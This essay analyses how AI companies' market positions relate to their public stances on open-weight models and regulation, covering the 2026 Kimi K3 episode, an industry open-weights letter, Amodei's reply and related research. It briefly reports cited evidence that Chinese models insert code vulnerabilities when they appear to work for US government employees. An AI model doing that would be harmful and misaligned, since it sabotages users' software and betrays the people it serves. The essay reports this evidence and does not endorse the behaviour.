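Only a handful of AI companies took detailed positions on SB 1047. In July 2026, more than 200 companies signed a statement on open weights within about ten days, in response to a Chinese model and what the US government might do about it. An analyst can therefore compare companies in many market positions at one moment.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

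Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked only Anthropic and OpenAI above Moonshot, and estimated that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The gap seemed wider in hacking, where a joint American and British government evaluation put K3 significantly below other leading models. Froman and McGuire describe that lag as about six months in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

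American officials had already considered restricting Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they discussed putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted light regulation blocked these plans, but some of them had left by the time K3 appeared. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in the week after K3's release Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for such conduct.

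Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who has no model to sell, argued for banning Chinese models from American business. The United States already bars Chinese cars and routers on security grounds, and AI models now write a lot of code. McGuire cited evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities when they appear to be working for US government employees. Retraining might fix this, but nobody could confirm the fix by inspecting the weights. His ban would cover both open and closed Chinese models but would not restrict American open weights.

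Start-ups that build on Chinese models had the most to lose. On 23 July, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to restrict the models, and a founder quoted in Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". That is probably an exaggeration, since many could have switched to a more expensive model.

### The argument of the letter

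*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared the next day. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

The signatories first argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They also argue that open weights create competition among sellers of chips, cloud hosting and applications as well as among model developers. They add that customers who run a model themselves keep control of their data and are less likely to get locked in to one supplier. These claims are largely true, and many of the signatories make money in the ways the claims describe.

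The safety claims are more debatable. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that openness may make AI safer because many teams can find and fix flaws, as they do in open-source software. The comparison is limited because a programmer can often find a mistake by reading source code, whereas reading a model's weights reveals very little about how it will behave. Still, outsiders who have the weights can run experiments that a hosted service would not allow. Supporters and critics of open weights both cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence for their side.

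The signatories ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask the government not to treat all distillation as theft.

The letter never mentions China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) pointed out. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, only Chinese ones. A company could therefore sign the letter in good conscience and still want the government to keep Chinese models out.

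### Who signed

The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, Willison counted 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. The table groups some of the best-known signatories by their apparent main source of revenue.

| Main source of revenue | Signed on 24 July | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Cisco |
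| Business software and cloud hosting | Microsoft, IBM | CoreWeave, SAP, Snowflake |
| Products that use models | Replit, Perplexity, ServiceNow | Notion, Uber, Zoom |
| Advertising | Meta | Google, Pinterest |
| Services based on their own models, many of them open-weight | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Nous Research, Liquid AI |
| Investments in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | General Catalyst |
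| Access to leading closed models | None | OpenAI (Anthropic did not sign) |

No company that earned most of its revenue by selling access to leading closed models signed on the first day, which fits the prediction from revenue source well. Forlini noted another reason for Nvidia to lead the campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own, so companies that run open models could eventually become its main customers. On 27 July Nvidia also launched an alliance to develop open security tools. Elastic and Redis, which had abandoned open-source licences and later returned to them, also signed the letter.

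One weakness of the comparison is that nobody knows how many companies the organisers asked or how many refused. Apple, Oracle and Salesforce were not on the 3 August list, but hardly anyone concluded that they opposed open weights. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were also absent, though they stood to lose the most from restrictions on Chinese models.

Google's initial absence from the letter was easy to misread. On the day of publication, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted Google among the closed-model leaders that would gain from a crackdown. But the New York Times later found that Google's executives had been among those worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Google earns most of its money from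 advertising and also rents computers to customers who run open models on them, so its signature is less surprising than its closed Gemini models suggest. Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body to test advanced models before release. The letter does not reject testing, so Google could support both.

SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI business, also did not sign at first. But Musk gave the letter his "full support" on the day it appeared, and SpaceX signed later.

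### A third of the work for 4% of the money

Figures that Mozilla published that July may explain why so many companies that don't sell models care about open ones. Mozilla estimated that open models do roughly a third of the world's AI work but bring in only 4% of the revenue. If so, closed models bring in about 12 times as much revenue per unit of work.

That 4% leaves out what open models earn for other companies. When a business rents Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud to run Kimi K3 inside its own product, Nvidia, Microsoft and the business can all make money even if Moonshot gets very little. Most of the signatories can make money this way.

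The usage estimate is rough. According to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*, it draws on a survey of developers and on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets them choose among many models. Such developers may well use open models more than a large company with a contract for a single closed one. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report as showing that open models processed 20% of the text. At that share, closed models would earn about six times as much per unit of work as open ones, instead of 12 times. Closed models also still led on difficult tasks with many steps, so some of the extra money pays for better results.

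Mozilla, which grew out of the browser code that Netscape published in 1998, signed the letter on the first day. It has reason to present open models as popular and underfunded, though the 4% figure is not especially flattering.

### What a signature cost

Most companies gave up nothing by signing. None of them promised to release a model, and the sellers of chips, hosting and applications would gain if the government took their advice. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Nvidia's signature comes close to cheap talk, and an analyst could have predicted it from the company's accounts.

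OpenAI had more reason to hesitate, because a public defence of open weights could make it look inconsistent if it later asked for restrictions. But refusing to sign would also have had drawbacks, perhaps greater ones. Anthropic's absence led David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested a global ban on certain Chinese models, including ones that violate users' privacy, Fortune (2025) reported. In the week of the letter, it warned officials about powerful open-weight models. Its spokesperson told Axios that the country needed a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models quickly, but the company had not explained how open models would fit into one. According to the New York Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on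 Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. Greg Brockman said he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Both accounts could be true if his colleagues did the lobbying, or if they asked for something short of a ban.

The most natural way to reconcile all this is to suppose that OpenAI wanted room for American open models and tighter rules for Chinese ones. Those rules would protect both its closed models and gpt-oss, its open-weight family, from cheap competition. Nothing in the letter clearly rules out this interpretation.

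Soon after K3's release, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote more candidly on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because cheap alternatives reduce the profits that leading developers can invest in their next models and make investors less willing to fund them. Ball also warned that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape", as quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Interconnects agreed with the economics but welcomed the result, because slower progress at the frontier and wider use would give society more time to adapt. The argument about investment is in tension with warnings about safety, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, as more than 1,100 AI employees suggested that same month, could treat it as a point in favour of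 open weights.

### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published Dario Amodei's response to the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

Amodei described two fears and argued that a ban would do little about either. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. It might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so whether American businesses used Chinese open models would make no difference. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems,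 meaning they would not reliably act as their developers intended. He thought open weights could increase this risk, but that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to misuse them.

He proposed three other measures. The last column of the table is an estimate of who would pay for them.

| Proposal | Amodei's reason | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling | China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips | Chinese developers, Nvidia and other suppliers |
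| Act against industrial-scale distillation | It lets China stay within a few months of the leaders despite having fewer chips | Developers that train on rivals' models without permission |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Tests, instead of assumptions, should show whether open models are more dangerous | Every leading developer, but open-weight developers most |

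Nvidia had campaigned for a letter that could reduce Anthropic's profits, while Anthropic was asking for export controls that would reduce Nvidia's, and neither company was proposing to give up much of its own revenue.

The testing proposal would also apply to Anthropic, and Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But the same test can be harder for open models to pass. A closed model can rely on filters on its developer's servers, while a sensible tester of an open model has to assume that some users will remove its safeguards. A strict test could therefore keep the strongest models closed without any law against open weights. If those models are really dangerous, the test would be working as intended. It would also give Anthropic much of the commercial protection that Amodei said he did not want.

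He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He did not agree that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he wanted tests before release to settle such questions. He added that the tests would be effective only if China took part, which he considered possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, which a company would have little reason to do if it only wanted open models to disappear.

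Opposing a ban went against Anthropic's narrow commercial interest, though the company gave up less by doing so than it would have a week earlier, when fewer companies had come out against one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which criticises efforts to regulate open weights, unexpectedly supported part of Amodei's position. It observed that the government's own accusations concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Amodei's first two proposals address those two problems.

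### Anthropic's view in 2023 and 2026

Amodei had already made a large part of this argument on 25 July 2023 (official transcript published as *Senate Hearing 118-108*), before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman in May. He told the senators that open source was good for most fields of science and that small and medium-sized open models were not seriously dangerous. He said even the largest ones released so far posed fairly limited risks, and, "construed very narrowly", he was not sure he had an objection. But he thought the scaling of open models was "going down a very dangerous path". His main reason, which he repeated in 2026, was that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer monitor users or cut them off. He also called for testing and auditing, a way to recall unsafe models and a secure supply of chips.

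Anthropic was behind in 2023. Axios (2023) described it as slower than companies such as OpenAI to release products. By July 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, and its models led most independent benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its view of open weights hardly changed as its market position improved. If anything, Amodei became slightly more accommodating, since he now explicitly rejected a ban.

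A company that praises openness when it trails and warns against it when it leads would have behaved differently. Anthropic's source of revenue predicts its position better, because it sold access to closed models on both dates. Amodei may also have believed the same thing throughout, and his consistency is compatible with either explanation. However, Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 but was ahead of the open-weight developers, and the lead over open models is what matters in Habibi's theory.

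A week after the letter, Mozilla's chief technology officer answered Amodei's 2023 testimony in the essay *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). He argued that a developer can only cut off its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei feared were never customers. The second claim is too strong, since Anthropic has reported a cyberattack that used its closed model. Krikorian was more convincing in arguing that the developers of the strongest open-weight models mostly operate beyond Washington's reach. He also noted that the loudest safety arguments came as models were getting cheap. Amodei's warning doesn't fit that timing well, because he gave it in 2023, when open models were much less of a threat to Anthropic's sales.

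### Distillation

Companies whose models others want to copy object to distillation, while companies trying to catch up tend to defend it. McGuire noted that all three leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a massive scale. The three developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid rivals to do the same. The letter's signatories called distillation "a widely used technique" and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology.

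Meta's early Llama licences and xAI's licence for Grok-2 restricted distillation, but Meta and SpaceX signed a letter defending the practice in 2026, when both were trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's critics say its opposition to unauthorised copying is awkward because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

In principle, the two camps partly agree. The letter recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, and Amodei wrote that he agreed. Kratsios praised legitimate distillation while condemning large-scale covert copying. The camps could still disagree about how much copying is too much and whether sanctions count as a targeted measure.

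It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. McGuire pointed out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes in a similar style to Fable. This suggests distillation, but Claude's answers are now common on the web, so a model could pick up some of these habits without a secret campaign. Interconnects credited Moonshot's engineering and gave distillation a relatively small part at most. Moonshot reported that changes to the model's design and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. Brockman, whose company had warned about distillation, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. The closed developers benefit if people believe that their rivals mostly copied them, and supporters of open models benefit if people believe the opposite.

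The administration backed away from a ban after the industry protested, according to the New York Times report. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). That month Anthropic introduced new technical defences against copying. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Ten days later, Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* reported that limits on chips and protections against distillation threatened to delay Kimi K4 until 2027. The signatories had avoided the ban they feared, but Moonshot faced much the same pressure that Amodei had recommended.

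## Does market position predict what developers say?

The companies in these histories changed their positions often enough to allow a rough count. The table below includes a company if it took a public position on openness or regulation at two dates and the record shows roughly where it stood in the market each time. It omits Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are known mainly for what they released, and Elastic, whose moves closely matched those of Redis.

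Each part of market position scores a hit if it and the statement both moved in the predicted direction, or if neither moved much, and a miss otherwise. A company that rises in rank is predicted to become warier of openness and more willing to accept regulation, and one that falls is predicted to do the opposite. Revenue source counts only for openness and relative compliance cost only for regulation, because economic theory gives them priority on those questions. For the four software companies at the top, market share stands in for capability rank.

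| Company and dates | Change in market position | Change in statement | Rank | Revenue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On openness** | | | | | |
| Netscape, 1994 to 1998 | Lost browser share; browser sales fell to 13% of revenue | From secret code to praise for outside programmers | Hit | Hit | – |
| Microsoft, 2001 to 2014 | Still led in desktop systems; now rented out computers running Linux | From calling Linux "a cancer" to loving it | Miss | Hit | – |
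| Google (Android), 2011 to 2018 | Came to dominate smartphones; still lived on advertising | Promised openness both times | Miss | Hit | – |
| Redis, 2018 to 2024 | Lost customers to Amazon; still sold hosting | Dropped its promise of an open licence | Miss | Miss | – |
| Redis, 2024 to 2025 | Little change | Brought back an open licence | Miss | Miss | – |
| OpenAI, 2015 to 2023 | Went from far behind to first; began selling access | From promising openness to calling it a mistake | Hit | Hit | – |
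| OpenAI, 2023 to January 2025 | Lead shrank; still sold access | Altman said it had been on the wrong side of history | Hit | Miss | – |
| Meta, February to July 2023 | GPT-4 left it further behind; still lived on advertising | From limiting access for safety to opening up for safety | Hit | Miss | – |
| Meta, July 2023 to July 2024 | Nearly caught up; same revenue | Praised openness both times | Miss | Hit | – |
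| Meta, July 2024 to July 2025 | Fell behind; same revenue | Promised to be careful about what it opened | Miss | Miss | – |
| Meta, July 2025 to August 2026 | Regained ground; began selling access | Championed open release again | Miss | Miss | – |
| Meta, August to October 2026 | Moved close to the top; sold more access | Said it would generally keep its strongest models closed | Hit | Hit | – |
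| Anthropic, July 2023 to July 2026 | Overtook OpenAI; still sold access | Warned about powerful open weights both times | Miss | Hit | – |
| **On regulation** | | | | | |
| OpenAI, May 2023 to May 2025 | Lead shrank; relative cost much the same | From asking for licences to opposing rules that would slow it down | Hit | – | Miss |
| OpenAI, May 2025 to September 2026 | Lost the lead to Anthropic; relative cost much the same | Supported a call to slow down | Miss | – | Miss |
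| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | Took the lead; cost moved both ways | From cautious support for a weakened bill to support for regular outside tests | Hit | – | Unclear |
| Meta, 2024 to 2026 | Just behind the leaders both times; still unable to recall open models | Opposed limits on open models both times | Hit | – | Hit |
| Elon Musk, before 2023 to 2024 | Started a trailing AI company that the law would cover | Supported regulation both times | Miss | – | Miss |

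Rank correctly predicts 8 of 18 cases, revenue source 7 of 13, and relative compliance cost 1 of 5, with one case unclear. A developer's stated position can move in either direction or stay the same, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Rank and revenue source both do somewhat better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Revenue source scores better than rank only because of the three cases in which a company kept its position on openness. In the ten cases where the statement changed, revenue source predicts four correctly and rank predicts five. What a company sells seems to predict fairly well which side it will take, but not when it will switch, perhaps because revenue sources change slowly.

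Meta accounts for 5 of the 13 rows on openness. If every company counted equally instead of every row, revenue source would correctly predict positions on openness 70% of the time, and rank would do so 34% of the time. Some of the scores could have gone either way. Redis changed its licence to protect its hosting revenue, which fits the theory, but it counts as a miss because hosting had been its business all along. Anthropic was ahead of the open-weight developers in both 2023 and 2026, so measuring its rank against them would change a miss to a hit. A more serious problem is that anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended.

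### Why famous reversals mislead

Market rank correctly predicts OpenAI's two reversals on openness, which are probably the best-known cases, but only 3 of the other 11 openness cases.

People remember the reversals that look hypocritical. Suppose 100 developers improve their market position over ten years. For reasons unrelated to their success, ten turn against openness, ten turn towards it and 80 stay where they were. Market position has no effect in this example. But the ten that turned against openness make good newspaper stories, and a reader who had heard only about them would think success always makes companies secretive.

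Lawsuits add to the problem because much of what outsiders know about Microsoft, Google and OpenAI comes from court cases, in which lawyers search for contradictions between what a company said and what it wanted. Nobody has gone through the files of a company that said the same thing for ten years. The table reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because it draws on the same histories.

### Three other explanations

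A leader may grow cautious because its models have become more dangerous, rather than to protect its lead. Sincere caution should depend on how dangerous the models are, and commercial caution on how far ahead the company is, so the two should move in opposite directions when a company's models improve while its lead shrinks. OpenAI was in this position between 2023 and 2025, and it became more supportive of open weights and less supportive of regulation, as self-interest predicts. Meta, however, raised new safety concerns in July 2025 after falling behind. The results of dangerous-capability evaluations would allow a better test. A sincerely cautious company should become more restrictive after a worrying result, even if the model belongs to a rival that takes no customers from it, and should want the same limits on its own models.

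Beliefs about openness may also determine the business model, since people can found or join companies that suit their views. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) gave a commercial explanation, saying that start-ups rarely open their models because "the model itself is all they have", while big companies have other services to sell. That may well be true, but the founders' views on openness could have influenced their decision to start a company that sells only its model.

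*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that leaders' beliefs affect the positions their companies take. It covers 9,917 public stances by 836 large American companies on nine issues, including climate change and abortion, between 2008 and 2025. When a company's board gained more Democrats, the company took more liberal stances. This held within the same company over time, so differences between kinds of business can't easily explain it. But these issues had little to do with what most of the companies sold, and executives may act on their beliefs less freely when the subject is their main product.

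To separate belief from interest, a researcher could look at what people said before they had a stake and after they gave it up. If Anthropic's revenue explains Amodei's warnings, a colleague who left for a chip maker should soon find open weights less alarming, whereas if belief explains them, the colleague's view should stay the same. A new chief executive at a company whose revenue hasn't changed would be a similar test. Microsoft's change of position on Linux is a poor test because its business and chief executive changed within a few years of each other.

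The remaining explanation is that governments and foreign rivals change what everyone says at the same time. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that the Biden administration asked AI companies to secure their model weights in 2023. Two years later, the Trump administration wanted fewer rules. DeepSeek's R1 also put pressure on all the American developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's small open Gemma models among the developments that followed. It compares them to how software companies in the 1990s supplied the free layer themselves and charged for what surrounded it. But Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, almost a year before R1, so at least part of that strategy was not a reaction to DeepSeek.

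If a shock alone determined what developers say, it would move them all in the same direction. After R1, Altman became more supportive of open weights within days, Zuckerberg had become less supportive by the summer, and Anthropic kept its old view, so the shock alone can't explain their positions. A shared shock better explains September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported Amodei's call to slow down, although their companies had quite different market positions.

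### What the larger studies measured

Researchers have also studied AI companies' political activity more systematically. None of the studies below measured market position directly, so they can only support or weaken parts of the argument.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines the responses to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The government published 10,068 of them in April 2025. The researchers read 45 closely and used a language model to sort all the responses by type of organisation and by outlook, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". A second model agreed with the first on outlook about 85% of the time. The researchers discarded 485 vague or unserious responses, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

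The technology companies did not speak with one voice. On open weights, their positions roughly match what revenue source predicts:

| Company | Main source of revenue | What it told the White House about open models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Opposed export controls on open weights |
| IBM | Business software and consulting | Open weights would help make AI safer |
| Cloudflare | Internet services | Allow the free global transfer of open-source models |
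| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Open or closed is a "false choice"; the country needs both |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Restrict exports of certain model weights |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again on regulation. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of laws would slow innovation, while Anthropic wanted to require developers to test their models if there was evidence of serious national-security risks. Revenue source can't explain this difference or their earlier disagreement over SB 1047.

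Amazon is harder to classify. Carvão and colleagues write that Amazon saw openness as a vulnerability, but in the passage they quote, Amazon only asks the government to consider how AI could improve cyber defence and doesn't mention open models. That view would also be odd for a company that rents out computers to run open models. I would leave Amazon out of any count until somebody has checked the full submission.

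The researchers conclude that positions vary with "business model, size, and perceived strategic advantage". This is a plausible reading of the submissions, but their study sorted companies by size and type, not by revenue source or capability rank. The White House asked for advice a few weeks after President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so companies had good reason to present whatever they wanted as a way to secure that leadership. Because the study covers only one date, it can't separate the effect of this incentive from a company's usual opinion.

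Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence people send to regulators. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US agencies. Removing very short comments, mass mailings and supplementary files left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They used language models to find each citation and compared the groups statistically, allowing for each comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

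In documents of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Trade associations often represent the same businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

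This goes against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Businesses' arguments weren't necessarily weaker, because a developer might describe its own tests without citing anything. About half of businesses' comments cited their own organisation's work, much like other commenters', but 64% of that work had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues did not record which policy a comment supported, so their data can't show whether companies argued for rules that suited them.

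Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
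|---|---|
| Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Funding or working with academics | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release | 9 |
| Prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described something closer to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company asks the government to turn its existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

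The experts' emphasis suggests that the common accusation, that market leaders want strict rules to keep competitors out, describes only a small part of what companies do. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also stresses resistance to regulation, including retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. But the number of interviews that mention a channel shows how often experts think of it, not how much influence it has. Wei's interviews also took place before SB 1047 forced companies to take sides on a detailed bill.

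Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Studies of comments and speeches, like the table above, don't capture this difference.

### Closer evidence from climate policy and pesticides

The political scientist Amanda Kennard (2020) came much closer to testing relative compliance cost. She used the idea of raising rivals' costs to explain why some companies support climate laws that would be expensive for them too.

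In the simplest version of her theory, two companies sell the same product, and a rule raises each company's cost per unit. A company gains only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the rival's cost rises by $10, the company gains if its own cost rises by $4 but loses if it rises by $6.

Foreign competitors that the rule doesn't cover make it harder for a domestic company to gain from the rule. With three domestic companies and no foreign ones, a company gains if its domestic rivals' costs rise on average by more than 1.5 times as much as its own. If three foreign companies also compete, its domestic rivals' costs must rise on average by more than three times as much as its own.

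SB 1047 would have imposed similar costs on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to this theory, neither could have expected to profit at the other's expense, and competition from China would have made a gain even less likely. The theory therefore explains OpenAI's opposition to the bill but not Anthropic's support. However, it fits AI only loosely because it leaves out fixed costs such as testing, which could help both companies by keeping smaller rivals out.

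Kennard tested her theory on the American climate bill of 2009, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. Her sample covered 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it had reported lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. She estimated the bill's cost to a company's rivals from how many of them were in areas that depended heavily on coal for electricity or had coal reserves.

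A company whose rivals were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more exposed was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill than the average company, after controlling for its own location, size and several other features. The result is a correlation, and coal areas differ from other places in their politics as well as their power stations. But the study measured relative cost separately from what companies said, which nobody has yet done for AI.

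Her article also describes how the electricity company Xcel changed sides. In 2004 Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement in Colorado, which voters approved anyway. It then found that the rule hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Xcel may also have learned that renewable energy was easier to manage than it had feared, so the two motives are hard to separate even here.

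A pesticide case holds danger constant better. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, describes how the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2002 for failing to ban a pesticide that it said was too risky for the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent and been the only seller, but by then other companies could make the pesticide too, so a ban would have made room for newer, more expensive pesticides still under patent.

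Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) describes Perlman's study of changes between 1996 and 2015 in how much pesticide residue American regulators allowed on food. She found that the companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. They could also influence the result by choosing which scientific data to give the regulator.

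This design deals with two of the rival explanations better than anything available for AI. Perlman controlled for each product's known danger, so danger alone is a less likely explanation. She also compared older and newer products from the same companies, so a company's general attitude to safety can't easily explain why it wanted stricter rules mainly for its less profitable products. A company might still know about risks that official safety measures miss, and some of the older pesticides may have deserved a ban whatever their makers' motives.

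An AI researcher could look for the same pattern by taking open models that are about as dangerous as a developer's own closed ones and checking whether the developer warns about them more when they take its customers. This would require independent safety tests of both kinds of model, including tests of open models with their safeguards removed.

### A study that could settle the question

The simplest study would test whether market position predicts the direction of a company's statements more often than the one-third expected from random guessing. If the true figure were 50%, researchers would need about 65 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table has 18 cases, and many involve the same companies.

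The researchers should choose companies before reading any of their statements. A reasonable sample would cover every company that released a general-purpose model after November 2022, plus the 20 largest companies in each of chips, cloud hosting and products that use AI. The researchers should collect all of these companies' public statements on open weights or AI regulation, including testimony, formal comments, essays and interviews. They should also record when a company said nothing, since silence may be the most profitable position. Conway and colleagues show that work on this scale is feasible. They used a language model to sort about 52,000 articles and press releases, then checked a sample by hand and found that only 3.5% of the stances it identified were not stances.

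Two people should score each statement without seeing the company's name or the date. They should use one scale for openness and another for regulation, and note whether the speaker means all models or only weaker ones. Language models could help with the scoring, but Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that language models' judgements of policy texts vary with the model and the wording of the instructions. The researchers should choose the model and instructions in advance, and compare the results with the human scores.

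A separate team should measure market position every month without reading the statements. It would record each developer's lead over its closed rivals and over the best open model, and the share of its revenue that comes from selling access to its models. Engineers and lawyers with no stake in the outcome should estimate what each proposed rule would cost each company. The team also needs results from independent safety tests and a record of what executives said before they joined the company.

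**Events.** The study should then compare statements from the 90 days before and after events that affected some companies more than others:

| Event | Companies to compare | What would point to self-interest | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a much stronger open model | Sellers of closed models and chip makers | Their positions move apart | All move together, which suggests a common shock |
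| A company starts selling access to its models | That company and others of similar rank | It alone becomes warier of open weights | No change, which suggests belief |
| Legislators exempt companies below a revenue limit | Companies just below and just above the limit | Support rises mainly among the newly exempt | Support stays the same on both sides |
| Independent tests find a dangerous capability in an open model | Companies that do and do not compete with it | Only its competitors call for limits | Both do, which suggests sincere caution |
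| A company changes its chief executive but not its business | That company and similar ones | Its position stays the same | Its position changes, which suggests belief |

The researchers should publish their predictions before the events happen. They could practise the method on the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, but companies' responses to those are already known. Revenue limits in laws may provide the cleanest comparison, because a company with $490 million in revenue has much the same models and worries as one with $510 million. But very few AI companies may be that close to any one limit, so the researchers would probably have to pool companies across laws in several states and countries.

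## How much to discount a safety argument from an interested developer

Nobody has run such a study yet, but policymakers still have to respond when a company that sells closed models warns about open ones, or a chip maker praises open models. How much they should discount the company's view depends on whether it asks them to take its word or gives reasons they can check.

### Testimony and argument

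When a developer says "Trust us, this is dangerous," the value of that testimony depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty, so a financial interest is a good reason to give it less weight. But "Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have copied them" is an argument, or at least a premise of one, and anyone can check it without knowing who said it or what they sell.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its source. A critic commits it by answering Dario Amodei's point about withdrawing weights with a remark about Anthropic's revenue, or by dismissing worries about concentrated power because Nvidia promoted the letter that raised them.

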